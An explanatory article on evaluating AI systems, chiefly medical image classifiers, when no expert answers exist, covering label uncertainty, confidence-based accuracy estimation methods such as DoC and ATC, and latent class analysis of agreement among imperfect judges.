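# Validating AI systems where no expert can supply the right answers

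## What does it mean to have no expert ground truth?

People who build or buy an artificial intelligence (AI) system usually test it by collecting cases, asking qualified people for the right answers, and counting how often the system's answers match. In many areas where AI systems are now used, this procedure fails because there are no qualified people, there are too few of them, or they disagree with one another. Validation without expert answers is the study of what evaluators can still learn about a system's errors in those conditions. Its methods come mostly from medical statistics and machine learning. AI safety researchers have adopted them because AI systems increasingly give answers that no person can easily grade.

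In a clinic without a radiologist, a program might miss a partly collapsed lung on a chest X-ray and class the image as normal, so the patient goes home. The general practitioner on duty may not see the problem either. The patient may come back in a worse state, go to a different hospital, or recover untreated. In none of these cases does anyone record an error against the program, so the clinic has no obvious way to learn that it was wrong.

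Such clinics are common. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* reports 1.9 radiologists per million residents in low-income countries, compared with 97.9 in high-income countries. In Uganda, health workers other than radiologists often read X-rays, with varying amounts of training, and *Optimizing Chest X-ray Referral Using Clinical Metadata* links this practice to late and mistaken diagnoses.

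### Ground truth, reference standard and label

Ground truth is the correct answer for a case, regardless of what anyone thinks. For example, a patient's lung either has collapsed or has not. A reference standard is the best available method of establishing that answer, such as a laboratory test or a panel of specialists, and it can be wrong. A label is the answer somebody recorded for one case. Evaluators score the system against labels because they have no other answers to compare it with.

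Papers on AI often use "ground truth" for all of these. *Evaluation of artificial intelligence on a reference standard based on subjective interpretation*, which appeared in 2021 in the journal *The Lancet Digital Health*, does too, but it adds a useful rule that evaluators should report agreement rather than accuracy when their comparator is not a reference standard. For example, if a program matches the clinic's nurse on 90% of films, it has 90% agreement with the nurse, but its accuracy is unknown.

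In skin cancer, expert opinion can differ widely from the labels. Dermatologists diagnose from a magnified image of the skin, but the field's most trusted reference standard is histopathology, the microscopic examination of removed tissue. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks of five designs on a public collection of such skin images and picked out images that every network got wrong. Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years of experience, then diagnosed 190 of these hard images and 80 easy ones that every network got right. Their agreement with the collection's labels, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is no better than chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.61 on the easy images and 0.08 on the hard ones. The dermatologists also agreed less with one another on the hard images.

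Some of this disagreement is due to blur, which gave the dermatologists trouble with 18 of the 270 images. Selecting images on which every network contradicts the label also picks up any mislabeled images, and it is impossible to tell from a low kappa whether the label or the dermatologist was wrong.

### Four ways of lacking an expert

**Experts may exist but work elsewhere.** *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), which reports a Kenyan trial, notes that sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, against an average of 3.9 in the rich countries of the OECD. If images can be sent to experts, the experts don't have to be on site. *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings* (Da Silva, de Andrade and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in nine Brazilian cities in which doctors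 who are not radiologists read chest films with and without a program called LuAna. Two thoracic radiologists read every film remotely, without seeing the doctor's answer or the program's, and a more senior colleague settles their disagreements. A trial can pay for experts to read every film, but a clinic in routine use has to decide how few it can send.

**Experts disagree.** In this case experts are available, but they don't agree on a single right answer. The fullest treatment is *Evaluating medical AI systems in dermatology under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023), which used photographs of skin conditions from consumer-grade cameras and a list of 419 possible diagnoses. Several dermatologists gave each case a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of what the condition might be. The usual scoring rule reduces these lists to one label. It gives a condition 1 point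 for a first place, 1/2 for a second and 1/3 for a third, splits the points between tied conditions, and treats the condition with the highest total as the truth.

In one case, the scoring rule combined six dermatologists' lists of possible diagnoses into the label hemangioma, a growth of blood vessels. Hemangioma scored about 2.8 points, against 2.3 for melanoma, a dangerous cancer. Yet five of the six dermatologists had listed melanoma, and one of them had listed nothing else. A program whose three guesses include hemangioma but not melanoma gets full marks.

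Stutz and colleagues replaced the fixed label with a probability distribution over diagnoses. From the dermatologists' lists they drew 1,000 samples of how likely each condition might be, scored the program against the leading diagnosis in each sample, and averaged the results. On the hemangioma case, the program without melanoma on its list now scored 70%, and a rival that listed both conditions scored 100%. Over the whole dataset, the usual scoring overstated performance by several percentage points. Accuracy varied by up to 4% between the most and least favorable samples, and at least a quarter of the cases had a markedly uncertain label.

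These figures depend on how far the evaluator chooses to trust the dermatologists and on the statistical model that combines their lists. Stutz and colleagues reply that evaluators who follow the usual rule also make this choice, without stating it, by trusting the annotators completely. That seems right, though it is still less certain how large the overstatement is than that it exists. They also distinguish annotation uncertainty, which comes from slips or inexperience in labelling and can be reduced with more or better annotators, from inherent uncertainty, which arises when a photograph does not hold enough information to decide the case. Two dermatologists who reviewed some of the most disputed cases attributed most of the disagreement to the photographs, so a larger panel would not have helped much with those cases.

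Disagreement among experts also makes it harder to tell skill from luck. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, compare an expert's expected score with that of a coin toss. If the label is the majority view, and each expert joins the majority with probability p, then another expert from the same population should score p. When three out of five radiologists agree, the expected score is 60%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. They checked this on 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had labelled. Three other radiologists scored about 95% where the labellers were nearly unanimous and 63% where only three of the five agreed. At spotting tubes and other medical devices, two of the four AI models tested scored more than 22 points below the radiologists where the labellers were nearly unanimous. Where only three of the five agreed, all four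 models scored about 4 points higher than the radiologists, mostly because the radiologists' score had dropped.

Evaluators sometimes respond by leaving out the hard cases. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) starts with 716 cases and keeps the 318 in which all three dermatologists thought the photographs were good enough to grade. It then drops another 240 because of how the public dataset stores its labels, which leaves 78 for the comparison. This makes the comparison between program and dermatologist fair, but it leaves the other 638 cases unscored, and patients will keep sending photographs that are hard to grade.

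**The right answer comes late, or only for some cases.** A biopsy result may take weeks, and the Kenyan trial counted treatment failures over 14 days. In *When the Diaphragm Deceives*, a case report, software flagged fluid beneath a lung on a chest film that no radiologist read, and ultrasound confirmed the finding. Using a different kind of test is a sound way to check a program, but if a clinic sends only the flagged patients for ultrasound, it can identify false alarms but not the cases the software missed. Statisticians call this partial verification. It is a persistent problem in tuberculosis screening, where a laboratory test may go only to the people the software flagged.

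**No human can judge the answer.** An AI system may produce an argument or code that nobody can check in the time available, or at all. Ground truth still exists, since the code either works or does not, but human reviewers cannot establish it. A second AI system could grade the first, but Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) argues in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* that this leads to an endless chain of monitors, since each grader must itself be graded.

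### What a complete set of labels would give

As a made-up example, suppose the labels exist and are correct, and a program has read the films of 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease.

| | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program flags | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Program clears | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of patients who have the disease, here 10%. Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, 890 of 1,000, or 89%. Sensitivity is the share of sick patients the program catches, 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of healthy patients it clears, 810 of 900, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of flags that are correct, 80 of 170, or 47%.

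Accuracy is the least informative of these measures when a disease is uncommon. A program that cleared everybody would score 90% on these patients, one point better than the program in the table, without finding any disease. Positive predictive value depends on how common the disease is. If prevalence were 1% and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the program would raise 8 correct flags and 99 false ones, and its positive predictive value would fall from 47% to about 7%.

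Many programs also attach a confidence to each answer. Such a program is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

All of these figures depend on both the program and the patients it was tested on. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system was tested on and the cases it now receives. It is called prevalence shift when the difference is that the condition has become more or less common. For example, da Silva and colleagues report that the Brazilian program's sensitivity for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, was 0.88 on the developers' own validation films and 0.55 on films from an outside set. Specificity rose from 0.49 to 0.87 and accuracy from 0.57 to 0.81, so anyone watching accuracy alone would have seen an improvement, even though the program now missed nearly half the atelectasis cases.

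### Why unlabelled data cannot settle the matter

A clinic without labels sees only the right-hand column of the table, which shows that the program flagged 170 people and cleared 830. Could the clinic calculate the rest of the table from its films and the program's answers?

The program's answers for 100 unlabelled images could all be right, or 30 of them could be wrong. The images, the answers and any confidence scores would be identical in both cases. Only the patients' true conditions would differ, and those are not in the data. Any accuracy estimate calculated from these data must therefore be the same in both cases, even though the true accuracy is 100% in one and 70% in the other. The estimate will be wrong by at least 15 percentage points in at least one case, and more computing power or a better model would not change that.

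The same image can have different correct readings, depending partly on where it comes from. A shadow on a lung film can be an old scar in a city where tuberculosis has become rare and active disease in a city where it has not.

The formal result in this literature comes from Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. They assume the evaluator knows exactly how images and true answers go together in the place where the program was tested, and exactly which images occur in the new place, which is far more than a clinic would know. They prove that the evaluator can determine an arbitrary program's accuracy in the new place if and only if added assumptions fix p(y | x) there, the probability of each true answer y given an image x. Somebody who knew p(y | x) could build the best possible program, so estimating accuracy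 is in general as hard as solving the task. It follows that no single method works for every kind of distribution shift.

Suppose the program in the table moves to a second clinic and flags 310 of 1,000 patients instead of 170. One explanation is a prevalence shift, in which more patients are sick but sick people look the same on film as before. Sensitivity is then still 80% and specificity 90%, so 310 flags imply 300 sick patients and 130 errors, an accuracy of 87%. Another explanation is what statisticians call covariate shift, in which the mix of images has changed but each kind of image is as likely as before to come from a sick patient. A flagged patient then still has a 47% chance of being sick and a cleared patient about 2%, which implies about 181 errors and an accuracy of 82%. The clinic's records are identical in both cases. Garg and colleagues build a similar case in which the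 evaluator sees the images as well as the flags, and the two explanations still give different error rates for every possible program.

Having a few labels may not be enough to evaluate a program. Suppose the program gives each film in a batch a 60% chance of disease, and a nurse marks 40% of them as diseased. If the nurse is always right, the program is overconfident. If the nurse misses four sick patients in ten and wrongly marks one healthy patient in ten, the true rate is 60% and the program is perfectly calibrated on that batch. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) proves that the true calibration error cannot in general be determined with a single annotator of unknown reliability. Having the same nurse label more films would not solve this problem.

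Even correct labels can be inadequate for evaluating a model that was trained on them. In *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, Talwar (2026) studies an evaluator who sees only a model's outputs on a test set that may have been part of its training data. The model could have memorised those answers and fail on other cases. Talwar proves that evaluation is feasible in this setting only if nearly all the cases that occur in practice come from a small set of recurring ones. A transit agency's chatbot may meet this condition because many passengers ask the same questions, such as the price of a monthly pass, and it doesn't matter whether the chatbot memorised the answers. Where cases rarely repeat, the evaluator needs either new labelled cases or some known structure in the right answers that can be used to check the model through further queries.

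Unlabelled data can still rule some things out. If two programs read the same 100 films for one disease and disagree on 30 of them, one program is wrong on each of those 30, so at least one of them has made 15 or more errors. The data do not show which. If the programs agree on every film, nothing follows about their accuracy, since both may be right on every film or wrong on every film. Corrada-Emmanuel uses this asymmetry between disagreement and agreement to build a logic of evaluation without answer keys. Estimating accuracy without labels requires an assumption that the unlabelled data cannot confirm, for instance that a given level of confidence from the program still corresponds to the same accuracy as before, or that two judges do not make the same mistakes. A label-free method should therefore be judged by what it assumes and how often that assumption is true.

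## Can a model's own confidence reveal its accuracy?

The simplest methods of label-free performance estimation use the confidence score that a program attaches to each answer. A clinic already has these scores, since the program produces one for every film. Most of the methods also need validation cases, which are labelled cases from the place where the developers tested the program. These cases show how confidence relates to correctness there. The methods differ in which part of this relationship they assume still holds at a new clinic.

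### Four estimates from the same cases

Suppose a program is right on 80 of 100 validation cases. Its mean confidence on them is 0.90, so it is overconfident by 10 points, and its confidence is above 0.75 on 80 of the 100 cases. At a new clinic without labels, its mean confidence on 100 cases is 0.84, and its confidence is above 0.75 on 70 of them. How accurate is it there?

**Average confidence** gives 84%. If a program is calibrated, its mean confidence over a batch equals its expected accuracy:

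estimated accuracy = mean confidence on the new cases

*Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence* (Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues, 2025) extends this to other measures with a method called confidence-based performance estimation (CBPE), which uses the program's probability that the patient has the disease. A flagged film with a probability of 0.9 adds 0.9 to the expected number of correct flags and 0.1 to the expected number of false ones. A cleared film with a probability of 0.2 adds 0.2 to the expected number of missed patients and 0.8 to the expected number of correct clearances. From these four totals, the evaluator can estimate sensitivity, positive predictive value or any other measure based on counts of right and wrong answers. CBPE also gives a range for each measure by treating each film as a coin toss with a known bias and calculating how likely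 each total is.

Kivimäki and colleagues prove that these estimates are right on average, and approach the true values as cases accumulate, if the program is perfectly calibrated on the new cases. Nobody can check that calibration without their labels. The range accounts only for chance variation, so a badly calibrated program can get a narrow range around a wrong number.

**Difference of confidences (DoC)** gives 74%. Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, proposed it because many programs are overconfident even on familiar cases. The evaluator starts from the validation accuracy and subtracts the drop in mean confidence:

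estimated accuracy = validation accuracy − (mean confidence on validation cases − mean confidence on new cases)

Suppose a program is 80% accurate on familiar data, and its average confidence falls from 90% there to 84% on new data. Its estimated accuracy on the new data is 80% − (90% − 84%) = 74%. This assumes that the program is overconfident by the same amount on both sets of data. Guillory and colleagues also tested a fitted version, in which the fall in accuracy for a given drop in confidence is first estimated from artificially distorted images.

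**Average thresholded confidence (ATC)**, from Garg and colleagues, gives 70%. The evaluator looks for a threshold t such that the share of validation cases above t equals the validation accuracy. In this example t is 0.75, because 80 of 100 cases lie above it and 80 of 100 answers are right. Then:

estimated accuracy = share of new cases with confidence above t

ATC allows for some wrong answers above the threshold and some right answers below it, as long as the two groups are equal in size. In the validation cases, for example, there might be 12 wrong answers above 0.75 and 12 right answers below it. The estimate for the new clinic is exact if the two groups are again equal in size.

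**Importance weighting** does not use confidence at all. As *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes it, the evaluator gives more weight to the validation cases that resemble the new ones. Each validation case x gets the weight

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

which is how common such cases are at the new clinic divided by how common they were in validation. The estimate is the weighted share of right answers. Suppose 60 of the validation films came from a fixed X-ray machine, and the program read 54 of them correctly. The other 40 came from a portable machine, and it read 26 of those correctly. If the new clinic takes 30% of its films on a fixed machine and 70% on a portable one, the weights are 0.5 and 1.75, and the estimate is 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 65% = 72.5%.

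This assumes covariate shift, meaning that a given kind of film is as likely as before to come from a sick patient. Garg and colleagues add that every kind of film at the new clinic must occur among the validation cases. Real films differ in far more than the type of machine, which makes the weights hard to estimate.

Average confidence is 10 points higher than the DoC estimate because it ignores the overconfidence in the validation cases. DoC and ATC differ because DoC follows the average confidence, while ATC follows the share of films above a confidence threshold. If ten films fall from a confidence of 0.80 to 0.70, the DoC estimate drops by one point and the ATC estimate by ten. If ten films fall from 0.99 to 0.79, the DoC estimate drops by two points and the ATC estimate does not change. It is impossible to tell from the unlabelled cases which estimate is closest to the true accuracy.

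### How large are the errors in practice?

Guillory and colleagues tested 12 types of image classifier on six variants of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Some variants were new photographs and others were sketches or artworks. An evaluator who assumed that accuracy had not changed would have been wrong by 23 points on average. Estimates of accuracy based on average confidence were off by 9.2 points, those from plain DoC by 7.2 and those from the fitted version by 5.0.

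In a newer comparison, *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested the methods on 18 sets of shifted images. The average error was about 8.5 points for ATC, 12.3 for average confidence, 12.7 for DoC and 13.8 for importance weighting. But the ranking varied across datasets. On handwritten digits, DoC was off by 2 points and ATC by 10 or more. An evaluator has no obvious way to know beforehand which method will be more accurate on a new clinic's data.

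How closely a language model's confidence matches its accuracy depends heavily on the model. *LADDER* (2026) reports expected calibration error, the average gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right at that confidence. The error is 0.58 for Mistral-7B, a small model, and 0.02 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Mean confidence cannot differ from accuracy by more than this error, so on the same questions, DeepSeek-V3.2's average confidence would be within about 2 percentage points of its accuracy, while Mistral-7B's could be off by as much as 58. A low calibration error on one set of questions does not guarantee a low error on another.

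### Chest X-rays from other hospitals

A clinic usually needs more than accuracy. Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues (2025), in *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*, extended DoC and ATC to the full confusion matrix, the table of correct and incorrect flags and clearances. They do this by treating flagged and cleared cases separately. For DoC, the estimate for flagged cases is:

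estimated positive predictive value = validation positive predictive value − drop in mean confidence among flagged cases

The evaluator does the same for the cleared cases, using the share of clearances that were correct in validation. The ATC version uses separate thresholds for flagged and cleared cases.

In the running example, suppose the program flagged 20 of the 100 validation cases with a mean confidence of 0.82, and 8 of those flags were correct. It cleared the other 80 with a mean confidence of 0.92, and 72 of those were correct. At the new clinic, it flags 40 cases with a mean confidence of 0.81 and clears 60 with a mean confidence of 0.86. The overall means are still 0.90 for the validation cases and 0.84 at the new clinic.

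The estimated positive predictive value is 40% − 1% = 39%, or about 16 correct flags out of 40. About 84% of the clearances should be correct, or 50 out of 60. Overall accuracy is then 66%, well below the 74% from plain DoC, because the program now flags more cases and its flags are often wrong. The same counts give a sensitivity of about 62%.

Flühmann and colleagues tested these methods on three public collections, CheXpertPlus, PadChest and ChestX-Ray8, which together contain almost 500,000 chest X-rays. On each collection, they trained separate classifiers for fluid around the lung (pleural effusion), an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly) and air around the lung (pneumothorax). They then estimated each classifier's performance on held-out X-rays from its own collection and on X-rays from the other two, and compared these estimates with the performance measured using the labels.

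The accuracy estimates were off by about 0.7 points on average within a collection and by about 5 points across collections. Estimates that are off by 5 points are good enough for detecting that a program has fallen from 90% to 70%, but not for choosing between two programs that are three points apart.

CBPE did much worse on sensitivity and failed badly on positive predictive value, probably because the classifiers were poorly calibrated. The confusion-matrix version of ATC performed best across collections. Flühmann and colleagues also tried recalibrating the confidence scores first but found no conclusive improvement.

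In another test, Flühmann and colleagues added two white bars to some of the X-rays, mostly those showing fluid around the lung, so that the classifier learned to use the bars as a shortcut. About 80% of the training and validation X-rays fitted this pattern. When the researchers raised the share of test X-rays that broke it, the classifier performed worse. The confidence-based estimates of its performance also fell, but not by enough to match the actual drop.

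### When the disease becomes rarer

The methods handled prevalence shift less well. In the CheXpertPlus test films, 38% of patients had fluid around the lung. Flühmann and colleagues drew new samples in which this share ranged from 5% to 95%, and every method's estimates became less accurate as the share moved further from 38%. The confusion-matrix versions did better than the others on measures that depend on prevalence, such as positive predictive value, but their errors were still high. They did worse on measures that should stay constant, such as sensitivity.

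It is easy to see why with a program that has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Out of 1,000 patients:

| | Prevalence 38% | Prevalence 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 342 | 45 |
| False flags | 62 | 95 |
| Positive predictive value | 85% | 32% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |

The program reads each film as before, so a film that used to score 0.8 still scores 0.8. If that score was calibrated at 38% prevalence, four in five such films came from sick patients. At 5% prevalence, only about one in four come from sick patients. The confidence scores of the flagged films are then much too high, and the clinic cannot tell this from the scores alone. Accuracy stays at 90%, so even a perfect estimate of accuracy would not alert the clinic that two out of three flags are now false.

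A clinic can correct for this if it assumes that only prevalence has changed. The program flags 14% of patients at the new clinic. It would flag 10% if nobody were sick and 90% if everybody were, so 5% of patients must be sick. Garg and colleagues describe the general form of this correction, importance weighting by the true answer instead of by the image. Sick validation cases get a weight of 0.05/0.38, or about 0.13, and healthy ones get 0.95/0.62, or about 1.53. The weighted cases give the correct positive predictive value of 32%.

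However, the disease may be as common as before, and the program's sensitivity may have fallen from 90% to about 21%. That would also produce flags for 14% of patients.

In *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026) build a method on this second explanation. They point out that average confidence is calculated only from a program's own outputs, so a program that gives one answer too often can look accurate if it is confident. They instead compare the outputs with the proportions of true answers in the validation data, assuming that these proportions have not changed. If 38% of patients are sick and the program flags 14% as sick, at least 24% of its answers must be wrong, however confident it is.

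This reasoning is sound where the assumption holds. It may well hold for radar, where Zang and colleagues expect the background clutter to change more than the share of targets. But at a clinic where prevalence had really fallen to 5%, the same reasoning would lead to a false alarm, since only 10% of the answers there are wrong. A clinic therefore needs some evidence about local prevalence from another source before it can choose between the two methods.

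### Trying out each possible label

*SUDO* (Kiyasseh, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that depends less on the confidence scale. The method gives the unlabelled cases each possible label in turn and compares the results. For a program that looks for skin cancer, it works as follows.

1. Run the program on the unlabelled images and sort them into bands by score, for example all images with a score between 0.2 and 0.3.
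2. Take a sample from one band and temporarily label every image in it benign.
3. Add an equal number of training images known to be malignant, and train a new classifier to tell the two groups apart.
4. Test this classifier on held-out images with known labels.
5. Label the same sample malignant, pair it with images known to be benign, and repeat the training and the test.

If most of the sample is actually benign, the first classifier learns from nearly correct labels and does well on the test. The second does badly because it has to separate benign images from other benign images. A large gap between the two results suggests that the band contains mostly one class, whereas a small gap suggests a mixture, in which case the program's answers in that band are unreliable.

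Kiyasseh and colleagues tried this with two skin cancer programs on 656 images that were unlike their training data. The programs' AUC, the chance that a program scores a random malignant image above a random benign one, had dropped from 0.88 and 0.92 to 0.56 and 0.67. The gap still tracked the true share of malignant images across ten score bands, with absolute correlations of 0.84 and 0.76. Ten bands are few points for a correlation, but the team found similar results on tissue slides and doctors' notes. The method also worked on a text classifier that they had deliberately trained for too long to make it overconfident.

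SUDO shows which answers may be wrong and can rank programs, but it does not estimate accuracy itself. It also needs correct labels in the held-out set. When Kiyasseh and colleagues flipped half of those labels in simulated data, the correlation fell from 0.99 to 0.33. The method can also fail when the two classes relate to each other very differently in the new data.

### Class-wise calibration and an outside reference

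Two papers from 2026 try to repair the confidence methods. The first, *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, by Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, presents a tool called MOVAL. Most earlier methods apply one correction to all of a program's answers. When some conditions are rare, programs tend to be overconfident about the common answers and underconfident about the rare ones, so a single correction can estimate overall accuracy correctly and still be wrong about both groups. MOVAL fits a separate correction for each possible answer, so that mean confidence matches validation accuracy for each one. It can do this with DoC, ATC, or temperature scaling, which sharpens or flattens the confidence scores. It then averages the results of several such methods.

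The classification tests used two collections of small photographs with artificial distortions, as well as skin lesion images from seven collections not used in training. The average error in estimated accuracy was 3.1 points, down from 4.9 for the best existing method. The average error fell from 19.4 points to 15.8 for sensitivity and from 27.3 to 24.1 for positive predictive value. One of the photograph collections has 100 classes, some very rare, so the errors would probably be smaller on a simple clinical task. Even so, a clinic cannot use an estimate that is typically off by 16 points to determine whether a program catches 90% of melanomas or 75%.

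Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues designed MOVAL for new scanners and new sites, where the patients are similar but the images look different. They advise against relying on it when the population has changed or the new site defines the conditions differently. For more severe shifts, they recommend checking the estimates against a small labelled sample.

The second paper is by Li, Zhao and colleagues, who compared ATC, DoC and the rest to test their own method, FRAP. They argue that a program's own outputs become biased when the data shift, so the evaluator should also use a second model with broader training. They mainly use CLIP, which learned from a very large and varied collection of captioned images. Both models classify every unlabelled image. CLIP's raw scores are almost the same for every class, so FRAP rescales them until their spread resembles that of the program's scores. It then blends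 the two predictions, giving more weight to whichever model is more confident, and measures how well the program agrees with the blend. It sets a threshold on this agreement in the same way as ATC.

FRAP's average error was 6.5 points, against 6.7 for the best rival, and it came first on only 6 of the 18 datasets. On new photographs of the ten object types in CIFAR-10, a standard image collection, its error was 2.1 points, while no existing method did better than 7.0. On handwritten digits, its error was 12.4 points, against 2.0 for DoC. None of the 18 datasets was medical.

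Li, Zhao and colleagues also replaced CLIP's predictions with random ones. FRAP's average error rose only to 8.1 points, which they take as evidence that FRAP is robust to a bad reference. But FRAP beat ATC by only about 0.4 points with random predictions, compared with about 2 points with CLIP's, so most of its advantage over ATC depends on what CLIP has learned.

### A program that is confidently wrong

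The hardest case for all these methods is a group of patients missing from the validation data that the program misreads with high confidence. Image classifiers have long been prone to this. *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples* (2018) shows networks making high-confidence errors on ages, breeds and species that were absent from their training images.

Suppose the validation cases in the running example were all adults, and 30 of the next 100 patients are children. The program does as well as before on the 70 adults, with 56 right answers, a mean confidence of 0.90 and 56 cases with confidence above 0.75. It gives every child's film a confidence of 0.95 but reads only 12 of the 30 correctly.

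| | Result for the 100 patients |
|---|---|
| Average confidence | 91.5% |
| ATC | 86% |
| DoC | 81.5% |
| Importance weighting | 80% |
| True accuracy | 68% |

All four estimates are at or above the validation accuracy of 80%, so the clinic would conclude that the program works as well as ever. Average confidence and DoC go up because the children's films raise the mean confidence. ATC counts the program as correct on all 30 children, and there are no additional right answers below the threshold to offset the 18 errors. Importance weighting has no labelled children to weight, so its formula would divide by zero. If the evaluator does not notice this, the result describes only the adults.

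Guillory and colleagues measured something similar with ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs collected to defeat image classifiers. Accuracy on it was 87 points lower than on the standard test. Accuracy estimates from average confidence were off by 48 points and those from fitted DoC by 39, or by 29 when they fitted it on natural changes instead of artificial ones. Few real patient groups will be this hard for a model, since patients aren't selected to make it fail. But the methods also overestimated performance on the unusual chest films in the white-bar test, which was much milder. Those films made up a fifth of the validation set and got lower confidence than the rest.

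Class-wise calibration would help with the children only if the program's errors involved an answer it already often got wrong for adults. SUDO could also fail if sick children's films look like those of healthy adults. The temporary label "healthy" would then produce the better classifier, and the evaluator would mistake the program's errors for reliable answers.

An outside model has a better chance, because it may have learned from images of children. But FRAP's blend gives more weight to whichever is more confident. If the program is wrong with a confidence of 0.99 and the outside model is right with a confidence of 0.60, the program gets 62% of the weight. The outside model might also make the same mistake as the program.

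The clinic can often tell that a group is missing from the validation set even though it cannot see the model's errors. Patient records include age, so a non-expert could notice that the set contains no children. Flühmann and colleagues recommend that hospitals combine performance estimates with methods that detect and identify distribution shifts. The clinic could keep the estimate for adults and give none for children until someone qualified has checked some of their films. This would not work for a group that no record identifies, such as patients with an undiagnosed infection.

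## What can agreement among imperfect judges show?

A clinic that cannot rely on a program's confidence can bring in other judges, such as a second program, a nurse or a rapid test. When two judges disagree, the disagreement does not show which is wrong. With three or more, an evaluator can work out how accurate each one is from how often they agree, provided their errors are unrelated. The same reasoning applies to people, laboratory tests and AI models.

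Dawid and Skene (1979) developed a method for estimating the error rates of raters who had classified the same cases, without knowing the correct classifications. Hui and Walter (1980) did the same for diagnostic tests. Medical researchers call the approach latent class analysis because it treats each patient's true condition as a hidden, or latent, class.

In their basic form, both methods assume conditional independence, meaning the judges' errors are unrelated once the true answer is fixed. Suppose a nurse misses 20% of sick patients and a program misses 30%. Under conditional independence, both will miss 6% of sick patients (0.2 × 0.3). If some sick patients are harder for both to diagnose, the share will be higher.

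### Three judges and no answer key

The simplest case has three judges who answer yes or no and are equally accurate on sick and healthy patients. Two judges with accuracies a₁ and a₂ agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

This can be rearranged as:

2 × agreement − 1 = (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1)

The quantity 2a − 1 is 0 for a judge who tosses a coin and 1 for a judge who is always right. Suppose judges 1 and 2 agree on 74% of films, judges 1 and 3 on 66%, and judges 2 and 3 on 62%. The left-hand side is then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24 for the three pairs. Multiplying 0.48 by 0.32 and dividing by 0.24 gives 0.64, the square of judge 1's value of 2a − 1. That value is therefore 0.8, so judge 1 is right 90% of the time. Judge 2's value is 0.48/0.8 = 0.6 and judge 3's is 0.32/0.8 = 0.4, so they are right 80% and 70% of the time.

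However, 0.64 also has a negative square root. Judges with accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would agree exactly as often as these three do. To rule out this solution, the evaluator has to assume that the judges do better than chance. The calculation also fails if one judge is no better than a coin toss, because only two useful judges remain.

Dawid and Skene's method handles any number of raters and possible answers, and it allows a rater to be better at recognising some conditions than others. In its usual form, it works as follows:

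1. Take the majority answer for each case as a provisional truth.
2. Estimate each rater's error rates against it.
3. Recalculate how likely each answer is for each case, giving more weight to the more reliable raters.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

### How many tests does it take?

For most medical tests, sensitivity and specificity differ, so there are more unknowns than in the example above. Two tests can produce four patterns of results: both positive, both negative, only the first positive, or only the second positive. The shares of patients with each pattern add up to 100%, so only three shares are independent. But there are five unknowns: the prevalence and each test's sensitivity and specificity.

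| Design | Independent frequencies | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| Two tests, one population | 3 | 5 |
| Three tests, one population | 7 | 7 |
| Two tests, two populations | 6 | 6 |

T tests in one population give 2ᵀ − 1 frequencies for 2T + 1 unknowns. With two tests, a second population adds three frequencies but only one unknown, the prevalence of the disease there. The second population helps only if the disease is more common in one population than in the other, since otherwise both give the same frequencies. Each test must also have the same accuracy in both populations.

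That second condition can easily fail. For example, many tests for parasites are more sensitive in places where people carry heavier infections. *All that glitters is not gold* (Denwood, Nielsen and colleagues, 2024) recommends using at least three groups that differ in prevalence but all belong to the population in which doctors will use the test, such as children from different schools in the same region. With two tests, three groups give nine frequencies for seven unknowns, so the evaluator can also check whether the model fits.

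A study of 93 suspected wound infections illustrates the problem of having too few tests. *Comparative diagnostic evaluation of real-time PCR and culture for detecting pathogens* (Dehghani, Norouzi and colleagues, 2025) compared PCR, which detects bacterial DNA, with culture, in which a laboratory grows the bacteria. Both tests were positive for 58 wounds and negative for 25. Only PCR was positive for 9, and only culture was positive for 1.

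If culture is always right, 59 wounds were infected, and PCR has a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 74%. If PCR is always right, 67 wounds were infected, and culture has a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 96%. Both explanations fit the four counts exactly, as do countless others. Dehghani and colleagues fitted a latent class model to the two tests but did not interpret its estimates, because these depended on the starting values.

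They then added the Gram stain, in which a technician stains a sample and looks for bacteria under a microscope. With three tests, the model estimated sensitivity and specificity at 100% and 91% for PCR, 91% and 100% for culture, and 97% and 33% for the Gram stain.

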